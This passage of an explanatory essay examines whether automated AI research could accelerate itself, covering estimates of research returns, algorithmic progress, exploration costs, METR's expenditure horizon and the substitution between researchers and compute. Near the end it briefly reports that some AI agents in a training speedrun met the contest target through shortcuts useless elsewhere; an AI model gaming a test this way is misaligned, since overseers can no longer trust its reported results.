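| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and efficiency means needing fewer trials. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, within fixed constraints.

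SAT solvers have the highest r even though computer vision improves much faster. The ratio of 4.17 implies that the number of authors working on SAT grew by only about 9% a year, so modest progress came from a small increase in effort. The figure is rough because it combines the two-year doubling of Moore's law with a published finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues also assumed that β is positive in every field, so these four estimates can't be used to test whether software ideas get harder to find.

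Eth and Davidson think this kind of evidence favours acceleration. They compared rates of progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers, and concluded that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, which would mean r is above 1. The medians in the table are consistent with this conclusion, but three of the four intervals include values below 1. The Stockfish result is another reason for caution. Stockfish is the only one of these software cases with enough data to fit the full equation without relying on prior assumptions, and doing so gave an r about a third of the ratio-method estimate.

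### How fast AI algorithms improve

For language models, even the growth rate of A is in dispute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analyzed about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on standard collections of text. They began with a scaling law, a formula for how a model's error in predicting text falls as the model gets larger and trains on more text. In simplified form:

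error = a/N^p + b/D^q

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that each year multiplies N and D by fixed factors, as if newer models were larger and trained on more text than they really were. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so multiplying the two factors gives the yearly gain in efficiency.

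Their preferred version implies that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, a gain of slightly under threefold a year. The 95% interval runs from about 5 to 14 months. They chose this version from around 90 by testing how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. It assumes a constant rate of improvement, so it can't show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down, which anyone using the ratio method needs to know first.

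*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a gain of about 3.5-fold a year by a different method. It starts from measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, of the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The paper attributes the trend to growth in computing power and better algorithms, and assumes that experimental compute is the only input to finding better algorithms. This assumption rules out a software-only explosion, so the forecasts aren't evidence against one.

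Anson Ho's later best guess is tenfold a year for all of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also gives estimates that are higher than those in earlier work, but broadly consistent with them.

To see what these figures imply for r, it helps to count doublings. If research effort triples every year, it doubles 1.58 times. A threefold gain in efficiency is also 1.58 doublings, so r is 1.0. A 3.5-fold gain is 1.81 doublings and a tenfold gain is 3.32, which make r 1.1 and 2.1. The table adds two other rates of growth in effort:

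| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort doubles yearly | r if effort triples yearly | r if effort grows fivefold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Each efficiency figure also has a wide margin of error. If effort triples each year, the 95% interval from Ho and colleagues implies an r between about 0.5 and 1.5. Anson Ho's later interval, from twofold to fiftyfold a year, implies an r between 0.6 and 3.6.

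The threefold figure covers only pre-training, so it excludes later improvements such as fine-tuning, search, and having a model reason step by step before it answers. If pre-training improves threefold a year and the whole process improves tenfold, these other methods account for the remaining factor of 3.3.

The measures of research effort and efficiency gains must cover the same work. A laboratory's budget pays for every stage of training, so comparing growth in the whole budget with pre-training gains alone underestimates r. The tenfold figure avoids this mismatch, but some of the later methods are quite new, and their early gains may not last. If they don't, dividing growth rates would overstate r for the same reason it did with Stockfish.

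### Counting research effort

Research effort is at least as hard to measure as efficiency. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their study but couldn't decide whose research to count. Light got cheaper because of separate lines of research into better electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other things. Bloom and colleagues reported only the cases where they were confident that the research effort they counted matched the output they measured.

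Research effort is also hard to measure in AI. One could count only the people working at leading laboratories, or everyone who publishes on machine learning. In a new field, the narrower group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so counting only that group gives a lower estimate of r. Spending is also a poor measure of effort. If competition between companies doubles researchers' salaries, spending on them doubles even if their number stays the same. Headcount can mislead too, because newly hired researchers may be less productive than those already there.

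The largest uncertainty is whether to count computing power as research effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses growth rates for AI laboratories instead of counting researchers across the field. Converted to yearly multiples, its figures are about 2.3 for labour, about 3.7 for research compute and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. If only labour counts as effort, r is about 1.3. If compute counts for two thirds of effort and labour for one third, effort grows just over threefold a year and r falls below 1, to about 0.95.

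The difference is even larger for a software-only explosion. Adding AI researchers would increase only the labour input, which accounts for a third of research effort, so the effective returns fall to about 0.3. This estimate assumes that the input shares stay fixed however plentiful AI labour becomes, which depends on how far more thinking can replace more experiments.

Researcher counts provide weak support for the optimistic reading of the software estimates, because computer vision researchers also gained access to far more computing power over the decade in which their numbers grew. If that computing power produced part of the progress, crediting all the progress to researchers overstates the returns to their work.

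### Better data or better algorithms

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a similar claim from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. If they are right, developers have cut the cost of training mainly by finding, cleaning or creating better examples rather than by changing the training method.

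The estimates from Ho and colleagues can't settle this. Their formula treats newer models as if they had been trained on more text than they were. That advantage could come from a training method that extracts more from each page, or from better pages. Ho and colleagues mention using textbook-quality examples and removing poor data as ways to train on much smaller datasets.

Cunningham and colleagues cite Millidge among those who suggest that a lack of high-quality data could hold AI back. But they also cite Ho and colleagues for the view that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning that it works like having more data. If so, a shortage of text need not be a serious limit. Both views could be right if developers have got more out of each page by making the pages better, because the supply of good examples would then matter more than the supply of raw text.

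If most progress comes from improvements in data, measures of research effort should include the cost of producing that data. Laboratories pay experts to write examples and use computing power to generate and filter text. If this spending has grown faster than the rest of the research budget, leaving it out makes the estimate of r too high.

Millidge's claim also matters for predicting what would happen after AI took over the research. AI systems can write training examples and, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, check many of the answers automatically. That might let data keep improving at machine speed. But small models often learn from the outputs of larger ones, as DistilBERT did. A developer with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep training ever-larger teacher models at the pace of recent years, so gains from this method would probably slow.

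*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes isolating data's contribution to AI progress from that of model design. A simple experiment would train an old model design on new data and a new design on old data. If the old design with new data nearly matched today's models, that would suggest most of the progress came from data.

### Rising costs and acceleration

In autumn 2026 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas applied the argument about diminishing returns to AI in a post. According to Noah Smith's summary on his blog Noahpinion, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which they think makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

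The conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find fits the other evidence. In the notation used here, it means that β is above 0, as it appears to be in chess software and chip design. But AI research can still accelerate on its own when β is positive, as long as the research effort needed for further progress doesn't rise too quickly.

To double efficiency at regular intervals, a laboratory must increase its research effort by a factor of 2^(1/r) with each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 59% more effort than the last at r = 1.5, 100% more at r = 1, and 138% more at r = 0.8. If AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers doubles whenever efficiency does, then at r = 1.5 the laboratory has twice the effort for a task that needs only 1.59 times as much, so the next doubling comes sooner. In this simple case, acceleration is self-sustaining as long as each doubling takes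 less than twice the effort of the last.

A chart of spending per unit of progress doesn't directly show whether costs rise that fast. Part of the increase may come from higher salaries and chip prices rather than from ideas becoming harder to find. The choice of measure can also make the same progress look like a slowdown or like steady growth. If Stockfish gains 99 Elo points every year, its rating grows by a shrinking percentage while its efficiency doubles every year. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a measure that eventually grows exponentially when research inputs do. Cunningham and colleagues instead use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that self-sustaining acceleration requires research productivity to rise by at least 15% per point.

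The recent acceleration that Garicano and Imas describe makes r harder to estimate. If efficiency growth is speeding up, the ratio method understates r. But if some of the speed-up comes from AI tools that make researchers more productive, then effort has grown faster than staff numbers and chip purchases suggest, and leaving out the tools' contribution overstates r. The public data don't show which error is larger.

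## What it costs to find out which ideas work

Researchers spend a lot of effort on ideas that don't work. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent look for faster ways to train a small language model. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped, for a combined improvement of about 11%. The failures used little time and computing power, because each test took about five minutes on a single chip. If each had taken a week, the same search on the same chip would have lasted more than 13 years.

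Exploration costs matter for takeoff speed because AI may reduce some of them much more than others. An AI system can propose thousands of ideas in an hour, but a laboratory still has to find out which ones work.

### When to stop testing

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), Martin Weitzman worked out when a searcher should stop looking. In the simplest case, a laboratory tests ideas one at a time, pays a cost c for each test, and adopts only the best idea. It should keep testing only as long as the expected improvement on its best result so far is worth more than c. Money already spent on tests doesn't affect the decision, because the laboratory can't get it back.

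Suppose the gains from ideas follow an exponential distribution with rate k. Small gains are then common, large ones are rare, and the average gain is 1/k. If the best result so far is z, the next idea beats it with probability e^(−kz), and when it does, the margin is 1/k on average. The laboratory should therefore stop when:

e^(−kz) / k = c, which gives z = ln(1/(kc)) / k

For example, the average idea might make training 1% faster, and a test might cost as much as a 0.1% speedup is worth. The laboratory should then stop once it finds an idea that makes training at least 2.3% faster, which takes ten tests on average. If the cost of a test halves, the stopping point rises to 3.0%. Each halving of the cost raises the stopping point by only ln(2)/k, or about 0.69 times the average gain. The laboratory runs twice as many tests for the same total spending and ends up with a slightly better idea.

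Search also has diminishing returns even if good ideas never run out. The best of 10 ideas drawn from this distribution averages 2.9 times the average gain, the best of 100 averages 5.2 times, and the best of 1,000 averages 7.5 times. Each tenfold increase in testing adds only about 2.3 times the average gain, because a new idea helps only if it beats the best one so far, which gets harder as the best improves.

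### Rare successes and combined ideas

These results depend on how rare very large gains are. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Samuel Kortum (1997) showed that steady growth in research effort can produce steady growth in productivity if the distribution of search results has a thicker tail, known as a Pareto tail. In the simplest Pareto distribution, results start at 1 and the chance that a result exceeds *a* is *a*^(−α). A smaller α means a thicker tail and more frequent large successes.

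| Ideas tested | Average best result, exponential (in units of 1/k) | Average best result, Pareto with α = 2 (smallest result = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 56.1 |

With the thicker tail, each tenfold increase in testing multiplies the best result by about 3.2 instead of adding a fixed amount. Lowering the cost of a test also has a much larger effect. With α = 2, the laboratory should stop testing once it finds a result of at least 1/c, so halving the cost of a test doubles that threshold.

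If efficiency, A, is the best result so far, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of tests raised to the power 1/α. This gives the research equation again, with λ = 1, β = α and r = 1/α. The returns to research might therefore partly reflect how often researchers find exceptionally good ideas. But an r of 1 or more implies an α of 1 or less, and a Pareto distribution with such a thick tail has an infinite mean. A laboratory following Weitzman's rule would then never stop testing, whatever a test cost. The quality of real ideas is limited, so the tail must eventually get thinner, and the returns from this kind of search would then fall.

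Both models assume that researchers draw from a fixed pool of ideas. Weitzman's later paper, *Recombinant Growth* (1998), considers ideas that combine to form new ones. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas, so eventually only the capacity to test them limits progress. For example, 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs, and 1,000 make 499,500. In a year, a laboratory that can test 5,000 pairs could try every pair of 100 ideas, but only 1% of the pairs of 1,000 ideas.

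If AI research is like this, an AI system that proposes more combinations adds nothing once the laboratory has more than it can test. A system that can test them with fewer resources, or predict which 1% to try, would be very valuable.

### What laboratories spend on exploration

Computing bills give a rough idea of exploration costs at AI companies. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Press reports put training at $3 billion and research at $1 billion, but the $1 billion was a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training runs, which produced the released models, made up only 9.6% of the total.

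This share is uncertain because the spending figures came from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI also had to estimate the cost of each final run. The top of its ranges for GPT-4.5 is 100,000 chips running for 165 days at $3 per chip-hour, which comes to almost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing power for research and development, and Z.ai spent $216 million. The MiniMax share in the table below depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and falls to about 12% without that model family.

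Open projects provide more detail because their developers keep and share records. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) analyzed Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) used the training logs of Moshi, a model for spoken conversation from the French laboratory Kyutai.

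| Developer or model | What the share measures | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending on R&D computing | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, 2024–2025 | Spending on R&D computing | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, 2024–2025 | Spending on R&D computing | 22.6% |
| Olmo 3 | Chip-hours, without data generation | 17.8% |
| Moshi | Chip-hours | under 4% |

The rest includes more than exploration and failed work. For the three companies, it also covers generating training data, which is closer to production, and training models that the companies never released. Morrison and colleagues leave out data generation. Their 82.2% for development covers failed runs, trials of different settings and data mixtures, and ablations, in which researchers remove one component at a time to see what it contributes.

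Design and tuning took 71% of the computing power recorded for Moshi, ablations and safety analyses took 11%, and debugging and unusable runs took almost 14%. The 71% includes directions that Kyutai explored and later dropped, so the share for unusable runs greatly understates how much computing power went into ideas that didn't work out.

New kinds of work need more exploration. In total, Moshi's fairly standard language model took about 6.5 times as much compute as its final training run alone. For the main speech model, which was much more original, the ratio was about 40. In Olmo 3, development took 68.5% of the chip-hours in pre-training but more than 91% in every later stage. Morrison and colleagues had put development at only about half of the total for earlier models with a simpler training process. They attribute the increase to the extra stages, each of which needs its own experiments.

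Companies can also spend more on exploration even as their final training runs shrink. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, although the final run for its flagship model got smaller.

These shares exclude researchers' time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If computing took the other two thirds, and 90% of that went to experiments, experimental compute would be 60% of the research budget. Denain and Wu also note that chips often sit idle between experiments, so exploration probably accounts for a smaller share of calculations than of spending.

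The shares give a sense of how much perfect foresight would help. A laboratory that uses 10% of its computing budget for final runs could make a final run ten times as large if it already knew everything its experiments would reveal. That gain would be large but would happen only once. Better judgement could help more if it also led the laboratory to ideas it would otherwise never have tested. Rivals can get part of the same saving without foresight by copying the results.

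### The apple-picking model

AI might make some ideas much cheaper to find and leave others as expensive as before. Cunningham and Shetty compare this to picking apples. People can reach the whole tree, but they pick slowly. An AI agent picks faster for the same money but reaches only the lower branches. Let h be the share of the apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A the spending on humans and on the agent, and p and q their rates of picking. The share of apples still on the tree is then:

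h × e^(−p × x_H − q × x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−p × x_H)

Both kinds of spending reduce the first term, the low apples, but only spending on humans reduces the high ones.

Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples and picks five times as fast as people for the same money (p = 0.1 and q = 0.5 per $1,000). The agent picks 16% of all the apples for $1,000, and a human picks 10%. After about $4,400, both have picked 36%. After $10,000, the human has picked 63% and the agent just under 40%. An agent that has used $4,400 picks only another 4% of the apples with the next $4,400, so running a successful agent twice doesn't double the gain.

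The cheapest plan is to start with the agent and switch to humans when a dollar buys the same amount of progress from either. In this example, the switch comes after spending about $1,960 on the agent. By then the agent has picked a quarter of the apples, which would have cost about $2,880 in human labour. Using the agent first therefore saves about $900, much less than the $4,400 at which human and agent have made equal progress.

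In most models of AI research, better AI permanently speeds up progress. In the apple-picking model, each new agent causes a jump in progress as it clears the branches within its reach, and then the pace returns to the human rate. Cunningham and Shetty think overall progress would probably still look smooth, because developers release new models often and human discoveries give agents more to work on.

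Agents can also keep the process going themselves if each generation's gains let the next reach high enough. Suppose each extra unit of reach exposes two apples, and each apple adds 0.6 units to the next agent's reach. One extra unit then leads to 1.2 units in the next generation and 1.44 in the one after. If each unit exposed only one apple, the gains would shrink to 0.6 and then 0.36, and the process would die out. Acceleration therefore depends on how densely the apples hang just above the agent's current reach, which is very hard to know in advance.

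Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept. It leaves out the computing power that experiments need and assumes a fixed number of apples. If ideas combine as in Weitzman's later paper, every apple an agent picks could add new ones to the tree, including some on the lower branches. Successive runs of the same agent would then lose value more slowly than the model implies.

### The expenditure horizon

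One way to measure an agent's ability is to find the budget at which it and a human perform equally well. METR (2026) calls this budget the expenditure horizon and estimated it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

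To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most successful contestants and used an AI model to estimate how many hours each record had taken. The two contestants recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster. Combining both sources, METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. One contestant remembered tinkering for about 20 hours before one record showed any sign of working, while implementing a good idea could take as little as ten minutes.

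These two people each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing power across all their records. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." AI companies' spending looks very different, probably because a speedrun test takes minutes and a useful test at a large laboratory can take far longer. The speedrun therefore shows what exploration costs when tests are unusually cheap.

METR found no clear rise in the cost of a 1% improvement while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. This would put β close to 0, unlike most evidence from other fields. METR doubts the pattern would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of hours worked are weak. The earliest records had cost much less, about $200 per 1%, mainly because contestants could import techniques that other people had already discovered. Original changes took about eight times as much effort per 1% as copied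 ones.

For the comparison with AI, METR ran six models as agents, each starting from a record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR then re-ran each apparent improvement more than 40 times to separate real gains from random variation. The re-runs showed no improvement from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, for an expenditure horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, for a horizon of $3,300. Human contestants put in an estimated $250,000 of labour over the whole contest.

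Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup was inefficient because the agents always had the chips available and ran more experiments than they needed. A better setup would cut the cost but probably wouldn't raise the largest speedup the agents could reach.

The horizon depends heavily on what human progress costs. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The agents' improvements were modest, and their size is more informative than the dollar figures.

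These results may already be out of date. METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs with 18 models in a related contest to improve the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap between a starting point and a human result, Opus 4.8 closed 39%, Opus 5 54% and Fable 5 82%.

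Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap after one day and needed most of the next eight days to close as much again, so its progress slowed but didn't stop. The comparison between models isn't entirely fair, because the best Fable 5 run lasted three times as long as the best Opus 5 run. The figures are also each model's best result, on a different task from METR's, so they can't be converted into expenditure horizons. Even so, newer models seem able to find improvements that are considerably harder to reach than those found by the models METR tested.

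### Choosing which ideas to test

An agent could lower the exploration cost by choosing better ideas to test, even if each test costs the same. Researchers call this ability research taste. Suppose one idea in 50 works and each test costs $1,000, so a success costs $50,000 on average. A researcher who can recognize 80% of the bad ideas before testing them, without rejecting any good ones, needs about 11 tests per success and spends about $10,800. If the same researcher also rejects half of the good ideas, a success costs about $20,600, which is still less than half the original cost.

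AI can help choose which ideas to test only if good ideas have something in common. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, compares possible designs to points on a landscape whose height shows how well each design works. If the heights are random, testing one design doesn't help predict how well another will work, so AI can't help choose and the capacity to run tests limits progress. If the landscape has hidden structure, a system that learns it from past results could help a great deal.

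Earlier results do seem to help agents find better ideas. *Infrathon* (2026) tests agents on improving the software that trains and runs AI models. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it compared one long run with the best of two or four short, independent runs that used the same total number of chip-hours. The long run did better in 9 of 12 comparisons, so the agents usually gained more by building on their own results than by starting again. The exceptions all came from Opus 5.5 and included both tasks that involved a single small operation. On those two tasks, the best of four short runs did about as well as the long run across the two models.

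An agent can learn from its own experiments without having good taste in problems. The maintainer of the speedrun judged about 70% of the ideas from METR's two best agents good enough to adopt, but described most of them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely different values for the same few settings. It also measured where training lost time, and so found a better way to load data. The maintainer thought this was the best idea of the batch and the kind human contestants often contribute.

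The most valuable human ideas in the contest went beyond adjusting settings. METR (2026) grades records from shallow, such as installing a newer version of a software library, to breakthroughs that other developers widely adopt. Its example of a breakthrough is Muon, an optimizer that a contestant invented for the speedrun. According to Cunningham and Shetty, Muon cut training time by 21%, and developers have since used it in Kimi K2, a language model with a trillion parameters. An agent that matched this speedup by adjusting settings would have tied on the leaderboard but contributed much less to AI research.

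Cunningham and Shetty cite several other tests in which agents found superficial speedups but no new algorithms, and Karpathy found his agent timid on open-ended ideas. This evidence is from early 2026 or before, and much of it concerns agents working alone on a narrow goal. It shows little about how well current models choose research directions, or how much they help a human researcher who chooses them.

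### How cheaply a computer can check the answer

One reason to expect AI to get good at research is that computers can check the results. They can measure whether a new training method reaches the same standard in less time, just as they can verify a formal proof in mathematics. Developers can train AI systems on large numbers of such tasks, and an agent can try thousands of ideas without a person judging each one. Google's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the better versions, made one important piece of Google's training software 23% faster. It also found a scheduling method that recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power.

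In both cases a computer could measure the improvement directly, but much AI research is harder to check. METR notes that a developer may need to spend millions of dollars on training to see how well a new pre-training method works in a frontier model. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect agents to do least well at pre-training, where ideas that are expensive to test may need more human thought beforehand.

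Laboratories deal with this problem by testing ideas on small models first. Suppose a full-scale test costs $1 million and a small one costs $1,000. Testing 100 ideas at full scale would cost $100 million. Testing all of them on small models and only the best five at full scale would cost $5.1 million. An AI system that could predict full-scale results more accurately from the small ones would reduce the cost further.

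However, small tests can lead researchers to reject good ideas. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports that new algorithms, such as the transformer, bring larger gains as models use more computing power. Such an idea might show little benefit in a five-minute test, so a laboratory that relied on these tests would end up with small improvements that work mainly on small models.

Even checks that take few resources can mislead an agent. Two of METR's six models spent their budgets pursuing results that were random variation. Some of the better models found shortcuts that met the contest's target but would be useless elsewhere, such as stopping the training of part of the model being trained just before the end. Mathematics has fewer of these problems because a correct formal proof stays correct when someone rechecks it or applies it to a larger case.

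Slow tests also limit research in a way that money can't entirely fix. If a full-scale test takes three months, a laboratory can complete only four rounds a year, no matter how many AI researchers it has. With enough chips it can run many tests at once, but any idea that depends on an earlier result still has to wait for that test to finish.

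## Whether more thinking can replace more experiments

An AI company might automate its research and soon have the equivalent of a thousand times as many researchers, but be unable to buy more chips. They would all need the same machines to test their ideas. Software improvements alone might keep AI progress accelerating if the automated researchers could learn much more from each test than people do, but the acceleration wouldn't last if they spent most of their time waiting for results.

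Economists frame this disagreement in terms of the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

### Combining labour and experiments

The usual formula for combining two inputs assumes that σ stays the same however much of each input there is:

R = [w × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w) × E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

L is research labour, human and AI combined, and E is experimental compute. Both are measured as multiples of their present levels, so R starts at 1. The weight w equals labour's share of the research budget if the laboratory divides its money efficiently. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, R = L^w × E^(1−w).

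Suppose labour rises 1,000-fold, experimental compute stays at 1 and each has a weight of one half. At σ = 0.5 the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so:

R = 1 / (0.5/1,000 + 0.5/1) ≈ 2

Research effort only doubles. Similarly, a project with six months of thinking followed by six months of tests would take half as long if the thinking became instantaneous. At σ = 1, research effort rises by the square root of 1,000, or about 32-fold. The table shows results for other values of σ.

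| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

Any σ below 1 limits what extra labour can achieve, but the limit may be very high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, in which unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast as it is today.

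The ceiling also depends on experiments' share of the research budget. If that share is 60%, a plausible figure given what laboratories spend on computing, unlimited labour at σ = 0.5 multiplies research effort by only 1.7, compared with 10 if the share is 10%. If researchers duplicate each other's work, discovery speeds up by less than research effort rises. At λ = 0.6, a 32-fold rise in effort makes discovery eight times as fast.

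### A stricter condition for acceleration

If labour grows in proportion to efficiency and experiments don't limit research, progress accelerates when r is above 1. With a fixed stock of chips and σ = 1, we can replace L with A in the research equation and treat E as a constant:

dA/dt = constant × A^(wλ) × A^(1−β)

Growth now accelerates only if wλ is greater than β, so w × r must exceed 1. Only labour's share of the returns counts, because labour is the only input that grows. This means r must exceed 2 if labour and experiments have equal weights, or 3 if labour has a weight of one third. Most estimates of r for software are below 2.

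If σ is above 1, a 1% rise in labour eventually brings almost a 1% rise in research effort, so in the long run an r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is below 1, the effect of extra labour shrinks toward zero as labour becomes more plentiful. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that an explosion then requires a β below 0. They find this implausible because it would allow a fixed human staff to set off an explosion without any AI researchers.

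Progress can still accelerate temporarily when σ is below 1, and the closer σ is to 1, the more efficiency can rise before the acceleration ends. Suppose that r is 2.5 and the weights are equal, so that w × r starts at 1.25. Growth then stops accelerating once efficiency has risen 1.5-fold if σ is 0.5, fivefold if σ is 0.8, and 38-fold if σ is 0.9.

### What laboratories bought as chips got cheaper

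Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of four AI laboratories: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. The price of computing fell steeply relative to researchers' pay over this period. When that happens, a laboratory that wants the most research for its money buys more computing power per researcher. σ is the percentage by which computing power per researcher rises when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing.

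Two analyses of the same data gave opposite answers. With raw computing power as the input to research, the estimated σ was 2.58. Laboratories bought so much more computing power per researcher that labour's share of spending fell, even though labour became relatively expensive. If they could not easily have used computing power in place of people, they would have spent a growing share of their budgets on people.

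But calculations may be the wrong unit to count, because as the largest models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. So Whitfill and Wu also counted the experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than pay, because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if people were a poor substitute for experiments. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

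In the earlier example with equal weights, a thousandfold rise in labour would raise research effort about 330-fold if σ = 2.58, but would not raise it if σ = 0.

Both results held up in most of the checks. Using only DeepMind, which had the best data on pay, gave estimates of 2.30 and −0.01. But when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, the estimate based on raw computing power fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, although it is below 1, the value that matters most for an explosion. At 0.89, the thousandfold rise in labour would bring a 16-fold rise in research effort.

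The data are weak in other ways too. There are only 27 observations, and the staff counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no record of each laboratory's research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the near-zero estimate, because the number of large experiments a laboratory can run depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, and a constant ratio makes that number constant too. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

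There are reasons to doubt each version. Raw computing power is easier to measure. But accounting for the size of training runs changed the estimate of σ enormously, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right input. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is correct, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive.

### Testing substitution directly

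In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that the debate relies on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. A laboratory could measure σ by randomly giving its research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed results from such an experiment among the data they hoped laboratories would produce. They noted that the experiment would be expensive and suggested using AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both would be cheaper still.

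The size of the change matters a lot in such an experiment. With equal weights, doubling a team's labour multiplies its research effort by 1.33 at σ = 0.5, by 1.41 at σ = 1 and by 1.46 at σ = 2. Ordinary differences between teams could easily hide gaps that small. A tenfold increase would multiply research effort by 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 at the same values of σ, which would be much easier to tell apart. Researchers who ask managers about doublings might therefore learn how much each input matters today but learn little about σ. AI labour makes larger increases affordable, although the results would apply only to the kinds of work the AI can do.

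### Getting more from the same chips

One way to use thinking in place of computing power is to predict full-scale results from smaller tests. Whitfill and Wu include this ability in their model but hold it constant. If AI researchers could learn as much from tests one tenth as large, the same chips would support ten times as many tests.

Researchers can also skip tests that are likely to fail. The researcher in the earlier example who recognized 80% of the bad ideas needed about 11 tests per success instead of 50, which is equivalent to having 4.6 times as many chips. Perfect judgement would be equivalent to having 50 times as many, because every test would succeed. To gain more than that, researchers would have to find better ideas or do without the test.

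More efficient algorithms could do more than either, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs. According to Eth and Davidson, past algorithmic improvements have done this for both experiments and training runs. For example, the time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, so a laboratory that still tested its ideas by training models to GPT-2's level could run 700 times as many tests on the same chips.

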